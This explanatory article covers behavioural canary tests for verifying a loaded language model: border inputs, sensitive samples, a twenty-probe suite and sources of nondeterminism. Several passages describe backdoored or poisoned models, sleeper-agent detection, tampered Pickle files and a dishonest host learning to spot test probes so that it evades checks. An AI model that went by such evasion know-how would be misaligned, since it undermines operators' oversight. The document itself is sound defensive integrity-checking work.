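# Behavioural canary tests for checking a model's integrity after loading

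## What a canary test checks after a model is loaded

A behavioural canary test is a short check that an operator runs each time they load an AI model onto the machines that will serve it to users. The operator sends the model a small fixed set of inputs and compares its answers with those recorded earlier from the approved copy. Matching answers are evidence that the loaded model is still the approved one. A mismatch suggests damage, a wrong setting, or a different model. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of gas.

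The models here are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools. A model's architecture fixes the sequence of calculations, and its *weights* are the learned numbers used in them. A *model load* is the process of reading the weights from storage into the memory of the machines that will run the model, and starting the serving software. The *serving stack* is everything between a user's request and the answer: the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), the prompt template (fixed text that surrounds each request), the settings, the numerical code and the hardware.

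A *canary probe* is a fixed input that the operator uses to check that a loaded model is unchanged. The operator compares the model's output with the probe's *reference answer*, which is a recorded output, or a distribution of outputs if the operator sampled several. The probes that run together after a load make up the *canary suite*.

### From the approved file to the first answer

The operator loads a model from a file or, if the model is large, from dozens of files that each hold part of the weights. The developer has already tested and approved this version. At this point the operator can compute a *hash* of each file, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and attach a *signature*, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. Checks like these, which examine the weights rather than the model's answers, are called *weight-level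 checks*.

A failing disk can return wrong bits, someone with write access can replace a model file, and a deployment script can point to an outdated version. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how a model saved in Python's Pickle format can also contain code that runs when the file opens. A tampered Pickle file can therefore alter the server as well as the model.

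The files are then copied over a network to each server. An interrupted copy can leave a file incomplete, and a local cache can mix an old part with new ones. The serving program also has to be copied to each server, usually as a packaged "image" from a registry. Scale AI's *Smoke Tests*, a checklist for its model-hosting software, lists the number one silent deployment failure as a serving image that the customer's own registry cannot supply.

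Next the loader places the weights in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. It often splits the weights across several GPUs and may convert them to a format with fewer bits (*quantisation*), which saves memory but slightly changes the outputs. The loader can put part of the weights in the wrong position or use the wrong scale in the conversion. Checking the stored file's hash cannot detect mistakes at this step, because the numbers in memory are no longer a byte-for-byte copy of the file.

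Finally, a canary test checks the serving software. Even with intact weights, a different tokenizer or template changes the model's input, and different numerical code changes its output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several sources of change in this software: the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software layer for GPU computing), the choice of GPU, compiler optimisations, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Because the first answer depends on all of these steps, a single canary request tests the whole path, but a mismatch does not by itself show where the change happened.

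### One probe, passed and failed

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. *T* is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at a temperature of 0, serving software usually takes that token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*. The *log probability*, or *logprob*, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a next token. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely.

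One possible probe is "Complete with one word: at noon the sky is". The numbers below are invented, and in this example the operator accepts a difference of up to 0.01 in any logprob.

| | Logprob of "blue" | Logprob of "bright" | Word under greedy decoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | −0.357 (70%) | −1.609 (20%) | blue | |
| Load A | −0.358 (69.9%) | −1.604 (20.1%) | blue | pass |
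| Load B | −0.598 (55%) | −1.139 (32%) | blue | fail |
| Load C | −0.892 (41%) | −0.799 (45%) | bright | fail |

The change in load C is visible in its answer. Load B gives the right word, so an operator who compared only the text would have passed it. Only the logprobs show that the underlying calculation has changed.

The example also shows why the test should specify the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the approved model would give a word other than "blue" in about 30 out of 100 runs, so a single different word would be weak evidence that the model had changed. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but production answers can still vary because rounding in the arithmetic can differ from run to run. Some failures are therefore *benign mismatches*, differences from the reference answer that occur even though the model and its configuration are the approved ones.

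### Other uses of the word

A canary suite runs a loaded model on fixed inputs, and the operator hopes to find no change in its behaviour. In software operations, "canary" usually means a cautious release that uses live traffic to find out whether a deliberate change was a good one. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes this practice for AI systems. The new version takes a small share of the traffic, such as ten percent, while the old one serves the rest, and the system rolls the new version back automatically if its measurements get worse.

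*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a three-stage procedure for checking a candidate, which may be new weights, a new serving engine, a new quantisation scheme or new hardware. The candidate first runs on a fixed set of prompts. It then receives copies of live requests, with its outputs hidden from users, and only after that does it serve a small fraction of real traffic. The paper uses the word "canary" only for the last stage, but a canary suite most closely resembles the first stage.

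Security engineers use the word "canary" for a planted object that no honest user would touch. In the scheme NVIDIA describes, an engineer adds a few lines of code to a model file and leaves the file in a private repository. Loading the file triggers a lookup of a unique internet address, which raises an alert. Such a file can expose a thief, but it doesn't help determine whether the model now serving customers is the right one. Benchmark creators also put "canary strings" into their data, which are long random markers that let model developers filter the test questions out of training data. A model that can complete the marker has probably trained on a file that contained it.

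*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method close to a canary test. It uses ten simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and records four baseline replies to each. During testing, the method inserts two of the questions at random into every prompt and measures how similar in meaning each reply is to the baselines. It flags a reply if its similarity to even the closest baseline is below a set threshold. Like a canary suite, the method compares replies with recorded answers, but it does so during the model's ordinary work rather than as a check the model must pass after loading.

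### Smoke tests and known-answer tests

The simplest predecessor of the canary test is the smoke test, a quick check that a newly installed program starts and performs its basic functions. Scale AI's checklist applies smoke tests to language models after every installation or upgrade. In the first tier, which needs no model, the tester confirms that a small server returns each request unchanged. The second tier loads Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and allows up to 30 minutes for fetching the image and loading the weights. The tester then asks the model for a one-sentence hello at temperature 0, and any non-empty reply passes. This shows that the system runs, but a model with badly scrambled weights would also pass if it produced some text, because the test has no reference answer to compare with the reply.

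Cryptography has used a similar check, the *known-answer test*, for decades. A fault in a cryptographic module, the software or hardware that performs operations such as encrypting and signing data, can expose secrets without anyone noticing. To detect such faults, a known-answer test runs the algorithm on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. For example, the hash function SHA-256 must turn "abc" into a value that begins ba7816bf. Requirements that predate the current US standard, reproduced in Mozilla's *VE 09*, included a known-answer test for all cryptographic functions at power-up, along with an integrity test of the software.

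The current standard, FIPS 140-3, applies to cryptographic modules that US federal departments operate or that contractors operate for them. NIST, the US standards institute that issues it, includes self-tests among the areas it covers. The detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 (Federal Register, 2019). According to *OSSL_PROVIDER-FIPS*, the manual page for OpenSSL's widely used module, FIPS 140-3 requires a module to run its self-tests at every start, whereas validations under the previous standard allowed it to run them just once.

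OpenSSL's module, for example, first runs a known-answer test on HMAC-SHA-256, a hash that also depends on a key, because its integrity test uses that function. It then computes this hash over its own program file and compares the result with a value stored at installation. It also runs known-answer tests of its encryption, signature and other algorithms. The module's security policy for version 3.1.2, as hosted on the security-certificate site sec-certs, requires all the known-answer tests to succeed before any other use of cryptography. If any of them or the integrity test fails, the module enters an error state and provides no services until it is reloaded. *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2020), from the test laboratory atsec, lists the general rule behind this, that a module in the error state may not output data. OpenSSL also lets developers force any self-test to fail to confirm that the module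 responds correctly.

The same basic design works for AI models. An operator can check the stored model, check what it computes, and serve nobody until both checks pass. The method of comparing answers carries over less well, because a cryptographic answer is exact to the last bit. NIST's implementation guidance permits hashed representations of pre-computed values, according to *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. A hash of a language model's logprobs would be nearly useless as a reference answer, because the smallest benign difference in the logprobs would change the hash completely.

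Canary tests also differ from cryptographic known-answer tests in where the expected answers come from. A public specification defines the correct output of SHA-256, but a language model's answers can only be compared with those recorded from the approved copy, so any fault present at approval becomes part of the reference. A few known answers also detect faults much more reliably in a cipher than in a model, because a broken cipher gives wrong output on almost every input, while a model with altered weights may answer most questions exactly as before.

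### Causes of a failure, and the two testers

Apart from benign mismatches, the broad causes of a failed canary test are accident, cost-cutting and attack. Accident covers damaged files, stale caches and wrong templates along the load path. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by *substitution*, which means serving a different model, or a cheaper variant such as a heavily quantised one, under the approved model's name.

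*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. It distinguishes sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively straightforward to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. Subversion includes the *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They expect most attacks to work by poisoning training data. This normally happens before anyone approves the model, so the reference answers come from a model that is already poisoned. Canary tests are better suited to detecting tampering after approval.

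The mismatch alone does not show whether load B's logprobs shifted because of a careless quantisation setting, a provider's cost-cutting or an intruder's edit. How far a tester can narrow down the cause depends on what they have access to. An operator who holds the weights knows when each load happens and can set the temperature to 0, read logprobs, and block user access until the model has passed the suite. After a failure, the operator can hash the files and check the configuration.

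A customer who queries a model over the internet sees only its answers, sometimes with a few logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes the customer's task as a two-stage statistical test. The customer first records the model's behaviour when its parameters are θ₀. Later, when the parameters are θ₁, the customer queries the service again and decides between the hypotheses θ₀ = θ₁ and θ₀ ≠ θ₁. The test should raise few false alarms, miss few changes and use few tokens, since each query costs money.

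The customer also gets no notice when a model is loaded, so they have to test on a schedule. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), an outside monitor fingerprinted a model's behaviour every hour while the researchers, who hosted the model themselves, made five types of change, one at a time. The monitor flagged every change at the next fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours. These were discrete changes to a service that had been stable beforehand. If a provider had served a cheaper variant from the first day, the customer's baseline would have come from that variant, and later comparisons would have shown no change. To detect this, the customer needs reference answers from another source, such as a separate copy of the model if its weights are public.

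## Choosing the test inputs

Most of the obvious questions make poor canary probes. For example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at a probability close to 1, and small changes to the weights will hardly ever change that answer. They do shift the *logits* *z*<sub>i</sub>, the scores from which the probabilities are computed, but the logit for "Paris" is so much higher than the others that it almost always stays the highest.

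Suppose there are only two plausible next tokens and the temperature is 1. If the logit for "Paris" is 7 higher than the other token's, "Paris" has a probability of 99.9%. An edit to the weights that widens this lead by 0.02 raises the logprob of "Paris" by about 0.00002. If the two tokens were tied, the same edit would raise the logprob of the favoured one by about 0.01, roughly 550 times as much. In general, the top token's logprob moves by (1 − *p*) times the change in its lead, where *p* is its probability, so it barely moves when *p* is close to 1.

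The change is easier to see in the runner-up token, whose logprob falls by almost the full 0.02. An operator who records the logprobs of several tokens therefore depends less on well-chosen inputs than a customer who sees only text. Ordinary questions are even less likely to reveal a backdoor, since they do not contain the trigger.

Researchers have looked for inputs for which a small change to the model causes a large change in its output. They first used calculus to search for them on image classifiers, and more recently have used trial and error on language models.

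### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud host, keeps a copy, and wants to check with a handful of queries whether the hosted model has changed. An intruder may have planted a backdoor in it, or the host may have compressed it to save storage. He and colleagues called their test images *sensitive samples*.

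Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the list of class probabilities that the model gives for an image *x*, where *W* stands for the weights under test. Someone changes *W* to *W* + Δ*w*. The best test image *v* is the one for which the two models' outputs lie furthest apart:

*v* = argmax<sub>x</sub> ‖*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*(*W*, *x*)‖²

The customer does not know Δ*w*, so they cannot solve this directly. For a small change, however, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the difference in each class probability *f*<sub>i</sub> as approximately the gradient of *f*<sub>i</sub> with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change:

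*f*<sub>i</sub>(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*<sub>i</sub>(*W*, *x*) ≈ ∇<sub>W</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) · Δ*w*

The square of this product depends on the length of the gradient, the length of Δ*w* and the angle between them. The customer controls only the gradient, through the choice of image. He and colleagues therefore maximise its squared length, summed over the classes:

*S*(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖∇<sub>W</sub>*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)‖²

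They treat the squared difference as proportional to this quantity. That is true on average if the weights are equally likely to change in any direction, but a real attack moves them in one particular direction, so a high *S* makes detection likely but does not guarantee it.

For the last layer of a two-class classifier, ignoring bias terms, the formula simplifies to *S* = 4*p*²(1 − *p*)²‖*h*‖², where *p* is the probability of one class and *h* is the list of values that enter the layer. If *h* is held fixed, an image with *p* = 50% has about 640 times the *S* of one with *p* = 99%. Searching for sensitive samples is therefore partly a search for images with *p* near 50%.

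To make a sample, He and colleagues start with a natural image and calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect *S*. They adjust the pixels in the direction that raises *S*, reset any value outside the range 0 to 255 to the nearest limit, and repeat. They stop after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the image differs too much from the original. In the face-recognition test, the finished samples looked like ordinary portraits with mild blemishes.

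A single sample misses changes to some weights. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. When a neuron outputs zero, the weights that carry its signal onward are multiplied by zero, so a small change to them doesn't affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore choose samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so they build one greedily, at each step adding the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered. For the face model, ten selected samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, which left the outgoing weights of the other 800 unmonitored.

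He et al. tested the samples on several altered models and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. They counted a change as detected if the altered model gave at least one sample a different top label than the original model did.

| Altered model | One sample | Two samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser with a backdoor | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% with three |
| Traffic-sign classifier trained to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 100% (99.97% before rounding) | |
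| Image classifier converted from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.5% with six |

On the traffic-sign model, two ordinary images detected the change 10.6% of the time, and more than five detected it 41.6% of the time. Two sensitive samples picked at random from the candidates detected it 92.9% of the time, so the neuron rule adds about seven percentage points and the sensitivity search accounts for most of the remaining improvement over ordinary images. Compression was the hardest change to detect. It had lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 3.5 points, and one sample detected it no more than half the time.

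The form of the recorded output also mattered. When the model returned its three most likely labels instead of one, a single sample detected every altered model in the table. Adding the top label's probability to two decimal places did not help with the 8-bit model, because most of those probabilities rounded to 100%. These results are a reason for a canary suite to record more than the top label and to store probabilities at higher precision.

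### What does not carry over to language models

These experiments used image classifiers, and the gradient steps require inputs that can change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Tokens cannot, so the procedure must be modified to work on text. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops sensitive fingerprints for language models. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the ESF method selects inputs by analysing the values that reach the model's last layer, which requires access to its internals. The original sensitive samples also require the model's weights, but only when the tester creates them, so the customer of a closed model can use neither method.

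He and colleagues calculated *S* only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of modified that layer. An attacker who edits only earlier layers breaks this assumption. Those edits may still change the model's answers, but the method does not select samples to make that likely.

They also claimed that their method raises no false alarms, which is true if the same weights and input always produce exactly the same output. Language models on production servers often do not meet that condition, and an input tuned to magnify tiny changes in the weights may magnify rounding differences too. Legitimate updates also set off the test, so the customer has to generate new samples after each one.

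A later comparison, *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker results. It tested five ways of making sensitive images on three more modern classifiers, using three datasets and 270 models altered by changes that included backdoors, flipped bits, quantisation and fine-tuning. Sensitive samples changed label only about 6 percentage points more often than ordinary images. The gap was 42 points for samples placed at a steep *decision boundary*, where two classes score almost equally and the scores shift quickly as the input changes. These figures are averages for single images over many kinds of change, so they are not directly comparable with the 2018 detection rates for small sets. The ranking is still informative, and *SDBF* (2025), which introduced the steep-boundary method, also reports that boundary-based samples clearly outperform gradient-based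 ones.

One possible reason is that *S* also grows with ‖*h*‖², so the search can raise the score by finding an image that produces large internal values, even if that image is not near a decision boundary. Hoque and colleagues also showed that a dishonest host can learn to recognise sensitive images, a problem that operators do not face when they test their own servers.

### Border inputs for language models

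*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* defines a *border input* as one for which two or more tokens share the highest logit. At a low temperature, the model's output on such an input is extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights. The table below shows this for a toy model with two tokens, where an edit to the weights raises one token's logit by 0.02. Before the edit, that token was tied with the other token in the middle column and trailed it by 1 in the right-hand column.

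| Temperature | Probability if tied before the edit | Probability if trailing by 1 before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 26.9% → 27.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55% | 0.0045% → 0.0055% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88% | practically 0 → practically 0 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between two tokens' logits becomes a difference of 2, which makes the favoured token about 7.4 times as likely as the other. A difference of 1 becomes 100, and narrowing the original gap by 0.02 only reduces that to 98, which makes no visible difference.

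The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. The signal is the shift in the token probabilities that a change in the weights causes, and the noise is the randomness of drawing tokens. With only two tokens in play, the general formula reduces to:

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*² / *T*²

Here *p* is the probability of one token, *T* is the temperature, and *d* is the rate at which the gap between the two logits changes as the weights move. For a tied pair, *p* stays at one half, so SNR² grows without limit as *T* approaches 0. If one token leads by a gap Δ, then *p*(1 − *p*) is approximately exp(−Δ/*T*) at low temperatures, which shrinks much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so SNR² falls to 0. At a temperature of 0.01, the tied pair has an SNR² of 2,500*d*², while a pair with a gap of 1 has about 4 × 10<sup>−40</sup>*d*². At a temperature of 1, the two values are close, at 0.25*d*² and 0.20*d*².

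This ratio determines how many requests a test needs. For a given false alarm rate, the chance that the best possible test misses a small change depends on the product of the change's size, the SNR and the square root of the number of samples. With the same probe, detecting a change half as large therefore takes four times as many samples. The result holds only if the edit moves the tied logits relative to each other, since an edit that raises both equally leaves them tied. The paper proves that almost every direction of change meets this condition, though this covers changes in random directions better than edits designed to avoid detection.

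The researchers found many exact ties between logits, although in theory these should never occur because logits are real numbers with no reason to be equal. They attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and to run-to-run variation in the arithmetic. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two different logits can round to the same value. Small variations in rounding can then change which token the model selects, even at a temperature of 0.

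Border inputs make bad probes for an exact comparison of text because the approved model itself gives different answers to them. The operator has to compare how often each token appears, or the logprobs, instead. Harmless changes, such as a different GPU model, can also change which answer is more likely, so the operator should look for border inputs on the same hardware, numerical format and serving software that will run in production.

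### Finding them and testing with them

The paper's method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds border inputs by brute force. The tester sends the model very short prompts, ideally one token long, at the lowest available temperature. The tester sends each prompt three times and keeps those that produce more than one distinct first token.

Making three attempts per prompt is a compromise between missing border inputs and using requests on prompts that aren't border inputs. When two tokens are evenly tied, the model returns the same token twice in a row half of the time and three times in a row a quarter of the time. If 1% of candidates are border inputs, finding one takes an expected 400 requests with two attempts per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four. A fourth attempt lowers the expected number of requests only if more than three quarters of the candidates are border inputs.

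The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record its normal spread of answers. For a later check, the researchers chose five border inputs with three samples each, or 15 requests. Spreading requests over several prompts worked better, with five prompts at 10 samples each outperforming one prompt at 50.

The simplest decision rule raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference samples but not in the new ones, or the other way round. This rule is too strict with three new samples. When two tokens are tied, an unchanged model produces the same one all three times in one check out of four, and with five such probes it would fail about 76% of all checks.

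In the experiments, the researchers instead measured the *total variation distance* between the old and new answers (half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies) and averaged it over the five prompts. If a change makes the model always choose one token of an even pair, the distance for that prompt is 0.5. In the ideal case, an unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives the same answer three times, a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

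The operator can shorten the search by reading logprobs. One request per candidate prompt shows the gap between the top two tokens, so the operator can keep the prompts with the smallest gaps. This also works on deterministic serving software, where repeated requests at temperature 0 would never reveal a tie.

### Accuracy on altered models and on live services

The researchers tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and on altered copies of each from TinyChange, a benchmark of small weight changes. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found that 105 to 1,182 of them, or about 0.5% to 6%, were border inputs.

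They report accuracy as *AUC*, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. On models that had received a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still scored 0.87. It came close to logprob tracking, which needs more than the text.

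An AUC of 0.90 is impressive for changes this small, but it is not enough for a one-off check before serving. It means that a randomly chosen altered model would score below a randomly chosen unaltered one about one time in ten. Someone who monitors a service every hour gets many chances to notice a lasting change, but an operator who checks once after loading has to decide from that single check. Short requests take little compute, so the operator can send far more than 15 of them.

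The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 1,000 one-token prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including models that must produce reasoning text before they answer raised it to 78%. About two thirds of the endpoints had the five border inputs that the standard check uses. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. On most endpoints the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

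Border inputs hardly carry over from one model to another. Those found on one endpoint had only 1.07 times the odds of being border inputs on an endpoint with a different model. When two providers served the same model, the odds were still only 2.4 times as high. Since the models are supposed to be identical in that case, much of the remaining difference presumably comes from the serving stack, which is another reason to search for border inputs on the production setup rather than on a development machine.

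Before this survey, the researchers had checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. For most of the others, nobody outside the companies knows what changed, so the exercise shows that the method works on live services but does not measure its error rate there.

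### A suite of twenty probes

Border inputs are good at detecting changes, but they test only the first token after a very short prompt. A server can pass them and still cut off long documents or fail to stop at the end of an answer, so it makes sense to combine them with readable probes, whose results a person can judge at a glance. The suite below is an invented example for a chat assistant that can use tools. The *system prompt* in the last row contains the operator's standing instructions to the model and is part of the prompt template.

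| Probe | Input | Expected result | What it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Six one-token border inputs | Same spread of first tokens, similar logprobs | Slightly altered weights, different quantisation or numerical code |
| 7–8 | A page of prose and a page of program code, each cut off where two next tokens are nearly tied | Same spread of next tokens, similar logprobs | The same faults where they show only on longer inputs |
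| 9 | A request for a phishing email in a bank's name | Refusal | A version without safety training, missing safety instructions |
| 10 | A request for advice on recognising phishing emails | Helpful answer | An overly strict filter or system prompt |
| 11 | "What is the weather in Oslo?", with a weather tool available | One tool call, with "Oslo" as the place | Lost tool descriptions, a broken tool-call parser |
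| 12 | "What is 12 times 12?", with the same tool available | "144" and no tool call | A setting that forces tool calls |
| 13 | A short invoice, with a request for name, date and amount as JSON, a structured data format | Valid JSON with the right three values | Missing format controls, extra text around the answer |
| 14 | A request for a short Python function with nested loops | Code that runs | Lost spaces or line breaks when the tokenizer turns tokens back into text |
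| 15 | "Count from 1 to 5." | The answer ends by itself after 5 | A wrong end-of-answer token |
| 16 | "Count from 1 to 1,000.", with a limit of 50 tokens | Output stops at 50 tokens and the server reports the limit | An ignored length limit |
| 17 | A 20,000-token document with a locker number near the start, then a question about the number | The right number | Silent truncation of long inputs |
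| 18 | The same task close to the model's maximum input length | The right number | Wrong position settings, too little memory |
| 19 | A simple question in Japanese | A correct answer in Japanese with intact characters | Tokenizer or text-encoding faults |
| 20 | A question about the assistant's product name, which appears only in the system prompt | The right name | A missing, outdated or altered system prompt |

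Unlike the border inputs, the readable probes should have answers that the approved model gives with a wide margin, so that rounding differences do not cause failures. The operator can run each candidate many times on the approved model and drop any that ever fails to produce the expected result. The operator compares only the property being tested, since two valid refusals can differ in every word. Because the readable probes are chosen to be stable, they miss subtle changes. For example, a carefully quantised copy of the model might well pass all twelve.

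Several readable probes come in pairs. A model that refused everything would pass probe 9, and a server that attached a tool call to every answer would pass probe 11, so probes 10 and 12 check that refusals and tool calls appear only where they should. Probes 15 and 16 test two ways of ending an answer, one that depends on the model and one that the server enforces.

The long-context probes are meant to catch faults that don't affect short conversations. A model keeps track of word order through position settings, and many models need particular values for very long inputs. A model with the wrong values may still answer a short question well. Probe 17 places the number near the start of the document because a server that trims long inputs often removes the oldest text first.

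Probe 20 tests the system prompt, which can be wrong even when the weights are intact. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran with modified system prompts after bad updates or the actions of rogue employees. The probe asks about one fact in the prompt, so a correct answer shows that some version of the prompt is in place, but someone could have changed another line without affecting the answer. The eight near-tied inputs add some protection if the operator sends them through the full prompt template, because changing the text before an input usually shifts its logits.

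If each of the eight near-tied probes runs ten times and the others once, a full run takes 92 requests. Probes 17 and 18 account for most of the processing, so leaving out the short probes would save little time. Questions do not belong in the suite if their right answer changes over time or if they depend on a live outside service. Probe 11 needs only the model's request for the weather, not the forecast.

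When the operator approves a new version of the model, they can usually keep probes 9 to 20 and check that the new version still gives the expected results. They have to search for new probes 1 to 8, because most of the old near-ties will have disappeared.

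## Recording reference answers and setting the pass threshold

Once the probes are chosen, the operator records the approved model's answers. One recording per probe is rarely enough, because the same weights can produce different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The pass threshold must allow for these benign mismatches but be strict enough to detect a damaged or replaced model.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

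Random sampling is the easiest cause to remove. The operator can use greedy decoding or fix the *seed*, the number the software uses to generate its random draws. Logprobs contain no sampling noise, because the software computes them before it draws a token.

Rounding is harder to deal with. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup>, which a computer evaluates as 0, and 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>), which it evaluates as 0.1. The company's engineers also added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

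The order mostly changes because the size of the *batch* changes, the batch being the group of requests that the server processes together. To save time, the GPU's programs, called *kernels*, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation had been that a GPU's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit.

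The engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller model. Its outputs usually matched a reference run for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference. Short answers are therefore much safer to compare than long ones.

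A different GPU model or software version can also change the order of additions, and outputs sometimes vary even on a fixed setup. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that one prompt, run four times on an NVIDIA H100 with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, produced two different texts. In the paper's analysis, one logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens. Switching off the default kernel for one part of the model removed the variation. An operator should therefore test each setup for repeatability.

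Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities vary. They ran four models on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei accelerator, 50 times per prompt, in batches with other questions. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size. Probabilities fluctuated by about the same amount on every type of hardware, but two GPU types may still produce different values.

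### Reproducible inference and its cost

*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short texts.

The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, soon added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. At the time, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and it did not guarantee identical results when the model was split across more than two GPUs.

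Later measurements showed that the slowdown can be larger. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant matrix multiplication at up to 36.2 times the normal running time.

Researchers have since looked for methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. It recomputes only the requests that need reproducible answers. BlockLock instead uses ordinary kernels and fixes the size and layout of the batch, which added 0.5% to 0.8% to the response time on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a serving program will return the same answer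 whatever else is in the batch.

A canary suite can avoid most of this overhead because it runs before users arrive. The operator can keep the batch constant by sending the probes to the idle server in the same groups and order each time. If production uses the ordinary kernels, this approach also tests them, although only at one batch size. Deterministic mode would run the suite on the batch-invariant kernels instead, leaving the production kernels untested.

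### Exact match

The strictest pass rule accepts only an output identical to the reference answer. It works well for the readable probes, where the operator compares a single property, such as whether the answer contains "144". It can also work for logits if the operator has confirmed that repeated runs give bit-identical values. Qi and colleagues guarantee identical logits only for a fixed combination of hardware, software versions, number format, kernels and batch size, and they validate each deployment first.

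Exact match is unreliable between different setups. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated about a million tokens on each of several setups. They then recomputed each token choice on a reference setup with the same seed and counted how often the two choices agreed. The reference setup ran the serving program vLLM on one H200 GPU with 16-bit weights.

| Setup that generated the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
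|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 100% |
| A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Model split across four H200 GPUs | 99% | 98% |
| Different serving program | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit cache of earlier calculations | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |

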